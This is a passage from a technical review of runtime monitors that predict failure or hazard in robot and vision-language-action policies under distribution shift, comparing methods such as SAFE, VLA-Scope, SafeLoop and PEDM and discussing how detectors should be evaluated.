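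A low error rate can be misleading when failures are rare. In the paper's toy example, the most accurate predictor never predicts failure once failures make up 12.5 per cent of runs or fewer. It is right at least 87.5 per cent of the time and misses every failure. The researchers therefore also derived a bound for a weighted error,

(1 − λ) × (share of failures missed) + λ × (share of successes that trigger an alarm),

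where a small λ makes missed failures count for more.

Their drone took about half a second to stop, and the predictor received 20 images a second, so it had to raise an alarm at least ten images before a crash. In one set of tests the obstacles stood in random places, and in another some of them stood behind others, hidden from the drone at the start. A third set used an arm that picked up mugs. The table gives results for the arm policy with a middling failure rate:

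| Test | Policy's failure rate in simulation | Limit on prediction errors | Prediction errors in simulation | Real trials | False alarms | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, random obstacles | 25% | 12.8% | 10.1% | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Drone, hidden obstacles | 51% | 15.4% | 12.5% | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Arm, mugs | 22% | 13.0% | 10.1% | 30 | 3 | 1 |

The predictor caught all 11 failures in the real drone tests. With the arm, it made four errors in 30 trials (13.3 per cent), slightly above the limit. The researchers attribute the excess to the small number of trials and to differences between simulated and real images.

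The guarantee assumes that new environments come from the same distribution as the training ones. It covers a new arrangement of familiar obstacles, but not a wet floor if the floors in training were always dry. The predictor may still recognise the danger, but the guarantee no longer limits how often it will miss it. The researchers add that a policy with a 99.9 per cent success rate would need a very large number of training runs, because so few would fail.

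An engineer could count wrong predictions and use the earlier test to check whether the predictor has become less accurate. But once an alarm has stopped the robot, the engineer can't tell whether the robot would have crashed. The researchers found out by repeating the stopped drone flights without the predictor, but doing this near a pedestrian would be unacceptable.

### Checking after every trip

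The p-value test assumes that someone fixes the number of trials in advance. A working robot would more naturally check after every trip, and each check adds another chance of a false alarm. If it tested ten separate batches of harmless trips at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm could reach 40 per cent.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a test that allows constant checking:

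1. Before deployment, engineers use labelled data to calculate an upper bound, U, on the model's ordinary average loss.
2. They choose a tolerance, ε, for how much the loss may rise.
3. After each new result, the monitor updates a lower bound, L, on the average loss since deployment.
4. It raises an alarm when L > U + ε.

The lower bound comes from a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at once with high probability. If the rise in loss never exceeds the tolerance, the probability of ever raising an alarm stays below a chosen value, however long the monitor runs. The tolerance also brings the test closer to the definition of hazardous novelty, because an acceptable rise in loss doesn't count as hazardous.

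Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that monitors should distinguish harmful shifts from benign ones, not covariate shift from other types. In one experiment, they gave distorted images of handwritten digits to a network trained on clean ones, with a tolerance of 10 per cent. The only consistently harmful distortion was moving the digit within the image, although people would probably consider it the mildest. In another experiment, they added three levels of fog to photographs, and only the thickest consistently took the network's errors past the tolerance.

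A failure rate averaged over all trips since deployment can respond slowly after a long safe period. Suppose the robot fails on 1 per cent of its first 1,000 trips, and the alarm level is 6 per cent. If a change in the building then makes it fail on half of its trips, the average doesn't pass 6 per cent until the robot has made another 114 trips and failed on 57 of them. An alarm that allows for statistical uncertainty would take longer still.

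One remedy is to start a new test at every trip and raise an alarm when any test does. The recent tests contain no long safe period to dilute the failures. The guarantee is weaker, however, because a false alarm is likely eventually. If each test has a false-alarm probability of 0.001, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 1,000 trips. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies another method to harmful shifts and shows that the expected detection delay is shorter when the loss rises more. This method still detects a harmful shift only after the loss has risen.

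### Disagreement between models

All these tests require labels that show whether the model was right. A delivery robot can register a collision at once, but a person may have to check whether its camera software misread a distant sign. When labels are scarce, the monitor can instead count how often the model disagrees with a second model.

Disagreement is an unreliable measure of error, because the second model may be the one that is wrong. Amoukou and colleagues (2024) and Schirmer and colleagues (2025) proposed monitors that use no labels at all, but their guarantees depend on assumptions about the models that are hard to verify. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, avoid those assumptions by using a few true labels as a correction. In its simplest form, their estimate of the error rate is

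disagreement on unlabelled data + (true error rate − disagreement) on labelled data.

Suppose the robot's vision software disagrees with a larger model on 20 per cent of unlabelled images. On the images a person has checked, the two disagree on 18 per cent, but the robot's software is wrong on only 12 per cent. Disagreement therefore overstates the error rate by six percentage points, and subtracting this from 20 per cent gives an estimated error rate of 14 per cent. The corrected estimate is right on average even if the larger model is poor, though it varies less with a better model.

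Zhang and colleagues gave their monitor one labelled and 15 unlabelled examples at each step. In one experiment, they gradually added noise to photographs, and a classifier's average error passed the permitted limit at step 600. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 760. A version of Podkopaev and Ramdas's test that used only the labels raised one at about step 800, and a method without labels raised none during the experiment. In another experiment, a language model began to receive harder questions, and its error passed the limit at step 280. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, and the labels-only test did so at about step 530. The average time to an alarm fell from 509 steps with the weakest second model to 450 with the strongest.

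The second model therefore shortened the delays somewhat, but they still exceeded a hundred steps. That might be acceptable when a lens slowly gets dirty, but not when a glass door is three metres ahead. The two models can also make the same error. If both misclassify the door as open corridor, their outputs agree, and only the few labelled images can reveal the mistake. The researchers leave applications in robotics to future work.

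### Training a policy to ignore a shift

Engineers can also train a policy not to respond to irrelevant changes. Majumdar (2025), who also worked on both PAC-Bayes studies, presents a way to do this in *Deceptive Risk Minimization*. Robot data often contain small shifts, such as a change of table between recording sessions. Standard training shuffles the data and loses their order. Majumdar's method keeps the order and trains the network's internal features so that a shift detector can't use them to detect when the table changed.

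The detector works like a gambler:

1. It measures how far each new set of features is from the most similar other one.
2. It ranks that distance among those so far, as a fraction between 0 and 1. If nothing has changed, all fractions are equally likely.
3. It places imaginary bets that some fractions are likelier than others. Without a shift, the chance that its stake ever grows 100-fold is at most 1 per cent. With a shift, the stake can grow quickly.

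Training minimises the ordinary task loss plus a penalty for the gambler's winnings. The method is named after this penalty, because the features in effect deceive the detector.

Majumdar tested the method on a simulated arm that had to put a red block into a bowl. The 300 demonstrations were split into three equal groups, each with slightly different blues and greens for the table and bowl. With ordinary training, the gambler's stake grew rapidly soon after the first colour change, and the policy's success rate fell sharply when Majumdar later exaggerated the colours. With the new method, the stake stayed low and the policy performed well with the exaggerated colours.

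The method can be sensitive to its settings. In a toy classification task, its average accuracy varied from 51 to 72 per cent across a range of settings. Guessing would have scored about 50 per cent, and the highest possible test accuracy without the misleading clue was 75 per cent.

It also removes only the kinds of variation that occur in the training data. The demonstrations never varied the amount of red, so the features could be stable across all of them and still change when the table is red. Majumdar gives a subtler example in which a network recognises the bowl because it has little green and a lot of blue. This rule is stable in training but fails when the bowl and table swap colours. A weak detector creates a similar problem, because it can miss a shift that the features still contain.

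A greater safety concern is that the method could remove evidence of a hazard. Suppose the delivery robot's demonstrations took place first on dry days and then on wet ones, and nobody stepped into its path. The sheen on the floor shows when the weather changed, so the penalty pushes the network to discard it. The task loss would preserve it if the demonstrator had slowed down on wet floors, but if they drove the same way in both conditions, the network could learn to represent wet and dry floors identically.

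The policy would then have no visual cue to slow down. A monitor that read the policy's internal activations could also miss the wet floor, even if the original image showed it clearly. Engineers could reduce this risk by giving the monitor direct access to camera images and wheel speeds. A performance-based test would still work, because it could measure the longer stopping distance even if the policy's features didn't represent the water.

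## Predicting failure from inside the policy

The cost-based tests above can classify a shift as harmful only after a series of bad results. Other monitors try to predict, during an episode, whether the policy will fail in that episode. Some use the policy's activations, the numbers its network computes between input and output. Others use the actions it has chosen so far, or the spread among several actions sampled from it for the same observation.

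Most of this work concerns vision-language-action (VLA) policies, such as OpenVLA and π₀, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. According to *SAFE* (2025), these policies succeed 80 to 90 per cent of the time on familiar tasks and 30 to 60 per cent of the time on new ones, so an alarm that went off at every new task would often be wrong. Most of the simulated tests below use versions of LIBERO, a set of tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate.

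### VLA-Scope's two stages

Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026), in *VLA-Scope*, treat unfamiliarity and failure as separate questions. Their first stage runs once, before the robot moves:

1. OpenVLA converts the first image and the instruction into lists of numbers. VLA-Scope averages the image's lists and the instruction's lists separately, which gives 4,096 numbers for each.
2. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, estimates whether the situation is unfamiliar. If the probability is above 0.5, the second stage will monitor the episode.
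3. Another logistic regression chooses the most likely kind of shift from seven: background, camera, language, light, noise, layout or the robot's starting position.

The second stage begins after ten actions and updates its estimate after each one. It uses 53 numbers. Seven encode the kind of shift, and 14 summarise the robot's actions, such as how large its movements are, how much they change from one step to the next and how often the gripper switches between opening and closing. The other 32 are a compressed average of the policy's activations since the tenth action. The estimated risk of failure is

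p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w · x)),

where x is the list of 53 numbers, and b and w are weights fitted to episodes with known outcomes. Actions can be informative because a failing policy often lifts and carries an object that it has not actually grasped, or repeats a correction that has no effect.

The researchers tested both stages on ten tasks, each time training on nine and testing on the tenth. They used 500 ordinary starting situations and 1,400 shifted episodes, 200 for each kind of shift. The robot had up to 220 actions to finish a task. It succeeded in 751 of the shifted episodes and failed in 649.

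The first stage flagged 85 per cent of the shifted situations and 6 per cent of the ordinary ones, with an AUROC of 0.945. It detected every camera change, and the policy failed in 77.5 per cent of those episodes. It detected only 61 per cent of layout changes, which led to failure in 27.5 per cent of episodes. Every kind of shift produced both successes and failures, so a correct label was not enough to predict the outcome with certainty. The kind of shift alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.67.

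Of the 1,184 shifted episodes that the first stage flagged, 604 ended in failure. As a failure alarm, it would have been right about half the time. The second stage did better as evidence accumulated. These results cover all 1,400 shifted episodes, including those the first stage missed:

| Actions so far | AUROC | Failures above the threshold | Successes above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | 60% | 36% |
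| 30 | 0.77 | 58% | 14% |
| 60 | 0.85 | 71% | 13% |

The last column covers a single moment, so it makes false alarms look rarer than they were. By the 60th action, 381 of the 751 successful episodes (51 per cent) had crossed the threshold at least once, as had 84 per cent of the failures. A robot that stopped at the first alarm would have abandoned about half of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. In one false alarm, the robot had only paused while grasping an object.

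Waiting longer improves the prediction but leaves less time to act. Successful episodes typically lasted between 90 and 120 actions, so the 60th action came at least halfway through. In one missed failure, nothing looked wrong at that point, but the robot then hardly moved for more than 100 actions. AUROC reached 0.92 after 120 actions, when most of the successful episodes had already finished. Three-quarters of the episodes still running then went on to fail, so elapsed time alone would have helped predict failure.

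The first stage also limits what the second can catch. The first stage missed 216 shifted episodes, and 45 of them ended in failures that would have received no risk score in normal use. The missed episodes had a failure rate of 21 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for those it flagged, so its novelty score carried some information about danger. But it had been trained on examples of the same seven kinds of shift used to test it. A distance score that used only ordinary situations had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.945 for the first stage. The first stage also uses only the start of an episode, so it would miss a glass door that someone closed after the delivery robot had set off.

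### Conformal calibration

VLA-Scope raises an alarm when its risk estimate reaches 0.5. Most of the other monitors choose their thresholds by conformal calibration, a method for limiting false alarms. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, use a simple version:

1. Record N successful episodes in ordinary conditions, separate from any used to train the monitor.
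2. Note the highest score in each episode.
3. Sort these peaks and use the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k is (N + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the permitted false-alarm rate.

With 50 episodes and a permitted rate of 5 per cent, (N + 1)(1 − α) is 48.45, so the threshold is the 49th smallest peak. The guarantee assumes that a new successful episode is exchangeable with the 50 recorded ones, meaning that every ordering of the 51 episodes is equally likely. Its peak is then equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the ranking. It causes a false alarm only if its peak ranks 50th or 51st, which has a probability of 2/51, or about 3.9 per cent.

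Conformal calibration limits false alarms whatever the distribution of the scores, even if the score is unrelated to failure. It therefore doesn't ensure that the monitor will catch any failures.

Some monitors use a threshold that varies with time,

δₜ = μₜ + hₜ,

where μₜ is the average score of successful episodes at step t and hₜ is a margin. This allows for difficult moments, such as a grasp, when scores are normally high. However, a shift can slow the robot down, so that the grasp comes when the threshold is already low again. Lee and Har kept their threshold constant for this reason.

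Distribution shift also breaks the exchangeability assumption. Suppose engineers calibrate the delivery robot's monitor in bright corridors, and dim light raises all of its scores. Peak scores from dim trips would then tend to rank above those from bright ones, and the monitor might raise an alarm on every harmless evening trip. Lee and Har point out that the guarantee covers only successful episodes in ordinary conditions. Under a shift, engineers have to measure the false-alarm rate by experiment.

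### Learning from successful episodes

Failures are hard to collect because they take so many forms. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that had to put a square on a peg. It dropped the square early or late, failed to pick it up, or left it tilted in one of several ways. The paper's monitor, FAIL-Detect, learns only from successful episodes and treats departures from them as signs of failure.

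FAIL-Detect can use several scores. The researchers prefer logpZO, in which a network learns to convert observations from successful episodes into noise that follows a bell curve. The network then converts each new observation into a list of numbers, z, and the score is its squared length, ‖z‖². This should be in a typical range for ordinary observations and may be much larger for unfamiliar ones. Another option is random network distillation (RND), in which one network has fixed random weights and a second learns to copy its output on successful episodes. The copy tends to be poor on unfamiliar inputs, so the gap between the two outputs serves as the score.

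Both are surprise scores, so they can respond to harmless changes. In one of FAIL-Detect's tests, a robot whose training data contained only white and grey towels had to clean up a spill with a green one, and it could still succeed.

FIPER, the monitor from *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* that combines an observation score with an action score, also learns only from successful episodes. For the action score, it samples several possible movements, divides the space around the robot into cells and calculates the entropy of the sampled positions,

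−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of samples in cell i. Entropy is zero if every sample goes to the same cell and rises as the samples spread out. A wide spread can be harmless, for example when the robot could pass an obstacle on either side. A green towel can be harmless too. FIPER's designers found that failures tend to follow when unfamiliar observations persist and the actions are also uncertain. They tested it only on policies trained for a single task.

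### Comparing slightly altered policies

Sampling several actions from one policy mainly measures how many different movements the policy considers suitable. Lee and Har wanted to measure the reducible uncertainty that comes from gaps in the policy's training. Their method, perturbation-based failure detection (PFD), makes four copies of the policy and slightly changes some of the weights in each:

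W′ = W + (σ / √d) A Bᵀ,

where W is a table of weights with d inputs, A and B are narrow tables of random numbers, and σ sets the size of the change. The original and the copies all receive the same observation. If the policy learned well what to do in such a situation, small changes to its weights should make little difference. If it didn't, the copies are more likely to propose different actions. The score is the variance of the proposals, averaged over the last five decisions. The robot carries out only the original policy's actions.

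Lee and Har tested PFD on 6,000 simulated episodes with 12 sets of shifts, in which objects had moved, the surroundings had changed, or objects had new colours, textures or sizes. They also trained a real arm to put a green cup in a box, then gave it a black cup for 50 episodes. These are the AUROCs for telling failures from successes:

| Score | Simulated shifts (average) | Black cup |
|---|---|---|
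| PFD | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Entropy of sampled actions, from FIPER | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Variance of sampled actions | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Novelty, measured by RND | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Distance to clusters of past data | 0.63 | 0.82 |

The novelty score was the best for the black cup, perhaps because that test involved only one task and one kind of change. Its AUROC for the simulated shifts ranged from 0.54 to 0.97, so good results on one shift are a poor guide to results on another. PFD varied less, but fell to 0.64 in one set where objects had moved.

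PFD needs no training, but it does need a value for σ, which the researchers chose using episodes that included failures. The best value was 0.6 in simulation and 0.1 on the real arm. At 0.3, the AUROC on the real arm was 0.40, worse than chance. An engineer setting up PFD on a new robot with no recorded failures would have no direct way to tell that σ was badly chosen.

### Learning from failures

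Other monitors learn directly from recorded failures. SAFE trains a probe, a small network that predicts failure from the VLA policy's activations just before they become actions. The probe learns from episodes labelled as successes or failures. Every step of a failed episode counts as a failure, so no one has to mark when the failure began.

In one simulated benchmark, the activations from failed episodes gathered in the same region even though the tasks differed. In one example, they entered this region after the robot dropped a pot. A probe that had learned where the region is could therefore work on new tasks. *SAFE* reports these average AUROCs across several policies and two sets of simulated tasks:

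| Score | Tasks used in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE, simple probe | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| SAFE, probe with memory | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Distance to the nearest past activations | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| FAIL-Detect's logpZO | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Variance of ten sampled actions | 0.71 | 0.71 |

SAFE outperformed a distance score mainly on new tasks, where many unfamiliar activations did not lead to failure. On familiar tasks, it was hardly better.

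But SAFE's labels are crude. The early steps of a failed episode may have been fine, and the steps after a dropped pot show what failure looks like once it has happened. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an AI model watch videos of the episodes and mark when each failure began, for about one cent per failed episode. Their probe, VLA-TuG, learns only from the part of each failed episode before that moment.

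To test whether this gives earlier warnings, they measured the share of failures detected before the failure began, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40 per cent. Alarms unrelated to failure would score about 20 per cent at most. When the test involved a skill absent from training, VLA-TuG scored 39 per cent and SAFE's probe with memory scored 30. Both scored 40 on new tasks that could use familiar skills. On new tasks with a real robot, VLA-TuG scored 26 per cent and SAFE's probe scored 25, only slightly above the baseline for unrelated alarms.

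Labelled failures also make it possible to limit missed failures as well as false alarms. Podolinsky and colleagues used Learn then Test, a method that checks many possible thresholds against calibration episodes and keeps only those that very probably meet the targets for both. If no threshold qualifies, the method flags the monitor as unable to meet the targets. No threshold qualified in four to seven of 14 runs, depending on the targets.

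When Learn then Test supplied a threshold, it met both targets in every run on familiar tasks. On new tasks, it met the false-alarm target in 40 to 86 per cent of runs and the early-detection target in 57 to 90 per cent. The constant conformal threshold met its false-alarm target in at most 21 per cent of runs on new tasks. Learn then Test therefore performed better under shift, but its guarantee no longer applied because it too assumes exchangeability.

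Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, avoid failure labels by training a probe on successful demonstrations to estimate how much of the task remains. An alarm sounds when

r − (1 − t / T) > δ,

where r is the estimated fraction remaining, t is the time so far, T is the usual duration and δ is a threshold. If a task usually takes 100 steps, 40 per cent should remain after 60. An estimate of 70 per cent suggests that the robot is stuck.

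The researchers used VLABench, a different set of simulated tasks, to test how well this method detected episodes with noise, blur, colour changes or objects blocking the view. Its AUROC was 0.96, compared with 0.89 for SAFE's simple probe when that probe had not trained on that kind of disturbance. On new tasks, SAFE did better, with an AUROC of 0.92 compared with 0.85 for this method.

The progress probe could indicate normal progress while the robot is fetching the wrong object. When the researchers changed the instruction to name a different object, the probe's estimate stayed almost the same. The policy often ignored the new instruction too. In ten out of ten episodes, it reached for the original fruit after the researchers had named another.

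### Training on harmless changes

If a probe is trained on failures that all occur in strange surroundings, it could learn to treat strangeness as a sign of failure. One remedy is to train it on episodes that have irrelevant changes and often end in success. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) did this with contrast sets, which are versions of a task with deliberate changes. They added objects that did not get in the robot's way and reworded instructions without changing their meaning. They then reran the policy and recorded whether it succeeded. In simulation, 72 of the 87 contrast episodes used to train the probe for π₀ succeeded.

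SAFECAST uses these episodes both to train SAFE's probe and to calibrate its threshold. The researchers tested it under further shifts, including new objects, clutter and lighting changes. They computed the area under the curve over only the thresholds they tried, so their figures are lower than ordinary AUROCs and not comparable with them. On a real robot, the area rose from 0.26 to 0.38 for π₀ and from 0.55 to 0.67 for a related policy, π₀-FAST.

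The results are less impressive on F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures detected. For π₀ on the real robot, SAFE averaged 0.41 across thresholds and SAFECAST averaged 0.54, but flagging every episode as a failure would have scored 0.73. F1 ignores successful episodes that were correctly left unflagged, so flagging everything scores well when failures are common. Even so, SAFECAST was far from reliable with this policy.

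The researchers also added episodes with a relevant change to the probe's training, telling the policy not to do the original task, but this did not improve failure detection. Using every kind of visual and language change at once generally worked less well than using only extra objects and reworded instructions. Contrast sets can teach a probe to tolerate particular harmless changes, but the researchers acknowledge that it may still perform worse under others and that the method does not restore the conformal guarantee.

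### Accurate rankings and frequent warnings

A probe can rank dangerous moments very well in recorded episodes and still raise too many alarms. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) covered part of OpenVLA's camera image with a black rectangle, which reduced the policy's success rate from 57 to 17 per cent. In failed episodes, a probe trained to identify the steps shortly before a failure separated them from the other steps with an AUROC of 0.97. A score based on how much the policy's actions varied when the image moved slightly was no better than chance, at 0.50.

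But the probe gave an average of 3.3 separate warnings per undisturbed episode, with its threshold at the 95th percentile of its scores on those episodes. The policy often failed without any disturbance, so some of the warnings may have been justified, but many were probably false alarms caused by setting the threshold per step instead of per episode.

The AUROC of 0.97 probably also overstates how well the probe predicts failure. The training and test episodes used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the probe may have learned to recognise particular situations instead of general signs of failure. When the researchers shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it, the AUROC fell to 0.69. Mahato and Ren therefore present their results as evidence that OpenVLA's activations contain information about failure, not as a test of prediction in new episodes.

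### Failing a task and causing harm

All these monitors are trained or tested on whether the robot does its task, not on whether it does harm. A robot arm can fail harmlessly by missing a cup and running out of time, or it can put the cup in the right place but cause damage by knocking over a glass on the way.

*SafeLoop* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) predicts harm more directly. It defines a hazard as an event that risks damage or loss of control, and excludes ordinary failures such as a missed grasp. Hazards to the robot's body include collisions, getting stuck and uncontrolled movement. Hazards to objects include dropping or toppling them, and disturbing things that are not part of the task.

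SafeLoop's predictor uses recent images, the robot's joint positions, the instruction and the policy's proposed action. For each type of hazard, it estimates how likely it is to occur within a fixed number of steps, and how soon. About once a second, a separate controller lets the robot continue, saves its current position as a safe point, or moves it back to an earlier safe point. If the robot is moved back, the policy tries again and may choose a different movement.

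The researchers ran 384 simulated episodes with each system. These are the results with π₀ as the policy, as shares of episodes:

| System | Task completed | Hazard to the robot's body | Hazard to objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀ alone | 59.4% | 20.8% | 30.2% |
| SAFE, stopping after an alarm | 56.3% | 4.7% | 10.7% |
| SAFE, backtracking after an alarm | 58.0% | 4.4% | 9.9% |
| SafeLoop | 59.6% | 5.2% | 6.8% |

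SafeLoop cut both types of hazard by about three-quarters but hardly changed the success rate. About 40 per cent of its episodes still failed, while at most 12 per cent contained a hazard. At least 28 per cent of episodes therefore failed without a recorded hazard, and an alarm about those failures would not have improved safety.

SAFE was slightly better at preventing hazards to the robot's body. It was worse at protecting objects, because its score often rose only after the robot had dropped something. In a separate comparison, halting the robot whenever the predictor detected a hazard reduced task success to almost zero. On three tasks with real robots, SafeLoop reduced hazards by about 78 per cent on average and kept the success rate about the same. Lou and colleagues had to retrain the predictor on labelled images from the real robots, but they did not have to retrain the controller.

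SafeLoop's labels are a much closer measure of hazard than task failure is, but they cover only the hazards someone chose to include, and the predictor needs new examples for each new type. The categories also ignore how serious the harm is, so toppling an empty cup counts the same as toppling a pan of hot soup. If the warning comes too late, SafeLoop can move the arm back to a safe position, but it can't undo a spill.

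## Measuring whether a detector separates hazard from harmless change

SafeLoop's tests recorded hazards directly, while most tests of novelty detectors alter something and count an alarm as correct because of that change. To see how much this choice affects the results, Haider and colleagues ran three detectors on the same simulated task and scored them twice, first on detecting a change and then on warning of an accident in time to prevent it.

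### A robot arm in five altered conditions

A simulated arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper had to pick up a box from a table and move it to a goal. Its policy, which received 25 numbers describing the box, the gripper and the goal, succeeded in 99 of 100 ordinary episodes. The researchers then ran the same policy for 100 episodes in each of five conditions that had never occurred in training. They counted a drop as critical if the box fell to the floor, or onto the table from more than ten centimetres above it.

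| Condition | Episodes with success | Episodes with a critical drop |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99 | 0 |
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 14 | 52 |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 82 | 30 |
| Sphere instead of a box | 56 | 36 |
| Box near the edge of the table | 89 | 12 |
| Box moving at 0.25 metres a second | 44 | 68 |

Every altered condition produced both safe and dangerous episodes, so even knowing the condition with certainty would not be enough to tell whether the box was about to fall.

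Task success was a poor guide to safety. In 100 episodes with the heavy box, the arm succeeded in 82 and had a critical drop in 30, so at least 12 successes included a critical drop. The figures for the moving box also imply at least 12. With the large box, the arm failed 86 times but had only 52 critical drops, so at least 34 failures were harmless by this definition. A test that labelled episodes by task success would count those successes as safe and those failures as hazardous.

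### Scoring the detection of change

The simplest detector measured the distance from the current state to the most similar state in 100 ordinary episodes. The second used an LSTM, a network with a memory of earlier steps, to predict several steps ahead and took the prediction error as its score. The third, PEDM, scored errors in predicting the next state.

For the first evaluation, Haider and colleagues labelled every step of a disturbed episode as positive and every step of an ordinary episode as negative. The average AUROC was 0.90 for the distance detector, 0.89 for the LSTM and 0.90 for PEDM. By this measure, all three detectors performed well and about equally. But the positives include steps in which the arm was safely carrying a box that had merely started in an unusual place, and failing to flag those steps lowered a detector's score.

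### Finding the last moment to intervene

The second evaluation counted an alarm as useful only if the fallback, freezing the arm, could still prevent the drop. To find the last moment at which this would work, the researchers replayed each episode that had ended in a critical drop. They started from the same conditions, let the policy run until one step before the drop, and then froze the arm. If the box still fell, they replayed the episode and froze the arm one step earlier, repeating this until freezing prevented the drop. The simulation had no randomness, so each replay was identical to the original up to the freeze.

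They set each detector's threshold at the 99th percentile of its scores on separate ordinary data, without using any disturbed episodes. An alarm before the last possible moment counted as a catch. An alarm in a disturbed episode with no critical drop counted as a false alarm. The last two columns give results for the distance detector, the LSTM and PEDM, in that order:

| Condition | Drops that freezing could prevent | Average warning needed | Drops caught in time | Harmless episodes with an alarm |
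|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large box | 51 of 52 | 12.6 steps | 83 / 94 / 98% | 100 / 98 / 98% |
| Heavy box | 30 of 30 | 18.9 steps | 10 / 13 / 43% | 40 / 54 / 56% |
| Sphere | 32 of 36 | 16.3 steps | 58 / 69 / 81% | 97 / 97 / 98% |
| Box near the edge | 11 of 12 | 9.9 steps | 92 / 67 / 75% | 86 / 70 / 52% |
| Moving box | 27 of 68 | 20.2 steps | 18 / 32 / 29% | 100 / 100 / 100% |
| Average | | | 52 / 55 / 65% | 85 / 84 / 81% |

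All three detectors had an AUROC of 0.97 or 0.98 for the sphere, but the distance detector and the LSTM often raised their alarm only after the sphere had fallen. PEDM again did best with the heavy box. The distance detector did best with a box near the edge, but it also raised an alarm in 86 per cent of the harmless episodes of that kind.

Freezing the arm could prevent only 27 of the 68 critical drops with the moving box. The researchers don't explain why, but a likely reason is that the box moved by itself, so freezing the arm could not stop it from sliding off the table. A fallback that blocked or gripped the box might have prevented more drops. The other 41 drops therefore reflect the limits of the fallback, and no detector could have prevented them by triggering it.

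The published catch rates appear to be calculated from all critical drops, including those 41. If only preventable drops were counted, the averages would be about 61 per cent for the distance detector, 68 for the LSTM and 78 for PEDM. These rates are still poor. A monitor that ignored its inputs and raised an alarm at the first step of a random 81 per cent of episodes would have the same false-alarm rate as PEDM. It would catch about 81 per cent of preventable drops in time, slightly more than PEDM does. The other two detectors fall further short in the same comparison.

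False alarms were common partly because a single step above the threshold triggered an alarm. Requiring several such steps in a row would have delayed alarms that were often already late. The study covers one policy, one simple fallback and detectors that received exact measurements instead of images. Within those limits, it shows that a detector can have an AUROC of 0.90 for detecting change and still be almost useless for deciding when to stop.

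### What a sound test needs

The pick-and-place study and the problems with surprise scores suggest five requirements for a test of whether a detector separates hazard from harmless change:

1. **Changes of matched size.** If every hazard in the test is a large obstacle and every harmless change is a slight dimming, a detector that measures only the size of the change gets a perfect AUROC. If half of each group are large and half are small, its AUROC falls to 0.5.
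2. **Labels from outcomes.** Evaluators should run the actual policy from the same starting point with and without the change and record harm, not just task failure. They need several runs of each, because chance can affect a single run.
3. **Thresholds set without hazard data.** A robot's engineers won't have examples of hazards that nobody expects.
4. **Lead time.** An alarm should count only if the robot's own fallback can still prevent the harm.
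5. **Realistic base rates.** Evaluators should work out what share of alarms would be correct when hazards are as rare as they are in use.

Meeting the first requirement takes a measure of size that doesn't depend on the policy. This could be the average change in the pixels for a change in appearance, or the prediction error for a change in physics. The prediction error was the same for the delivery robot's better tyres as for the wet floor. The Haider study meets the third and fourth requirements and most of the second, but it did not match the sizes of its disturbances. Critical drops also occurred in 40 per cent of its disturbed episodes, a rate far too high for a working robot.

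### Thresholds for hazards nobody has seen

Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, point out that a high AUROC shows that a good threshold exists, not that an engineer can find it. They designed an experiment on image classifiers to measure how much it helps to know the threat in advance. It covers nine threats, including new classes, blur and images altered to deceive the classifier. For each threat, they choose the monitor's threshold in four ways:

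- with ordinary images only
- with ordinary images and examples of the threat in the test
- with ordinary images and examples of the eight other threats
- with all of these

The test images are always separate from the ones used to choose the threshold. Comparing the first two thresholds shows how much a monitor's results depend on examples that an engineer wouldn't have for an unforeseen hazard. Engineers who had such examples would normally use them to train the classifier itself.

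The rule for choosing the threshold can also fail. Dang and colleagues first chose the one with the best F1. In 116 of 864 experiments, this led the monitor to reject every test image. They attribute the problem to unequal numbers of correct and incorrect answers in the data used to choose the threshold. One alternative they tried was the geometric mean,

√(share of errors rejected × share of correct answers accepted),

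which is zero for a monitor that rejects everything.

### One correct alarm in six

In the earlier delivery-robot example, the detector caught 95 per cent of hazards and raised false alarms on 5 per cent of harmless scenes, but only about one alarm in six was correct, because only one scene in 100 was hazardous. In general, if π is the share of scenes that are hazardous, t the share of hazards caught and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

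πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

If a detector flags 95 per cent of hazardous scenes and 5 per cent of harmless ones, 95 per cent of its alarms are correct in a test where half the scenes are hazardous. That share falls as hazards become rarer, but the detector's AUROC stays the same. For half its alarms to be correct when one novel scene in 100 is hazardous, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to just under 1 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent, evaluators would need to test the detector on about 300 independent harmless scenes without a false alarm.

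In the pick-and-place test, PEDM caught an average of 65 per cent of critical drops, with an average false-alarm rate of 81 per cent. If only one novel episode in 100 were dangerous, PEDM would raise about 123 false alarms for every useful warning.

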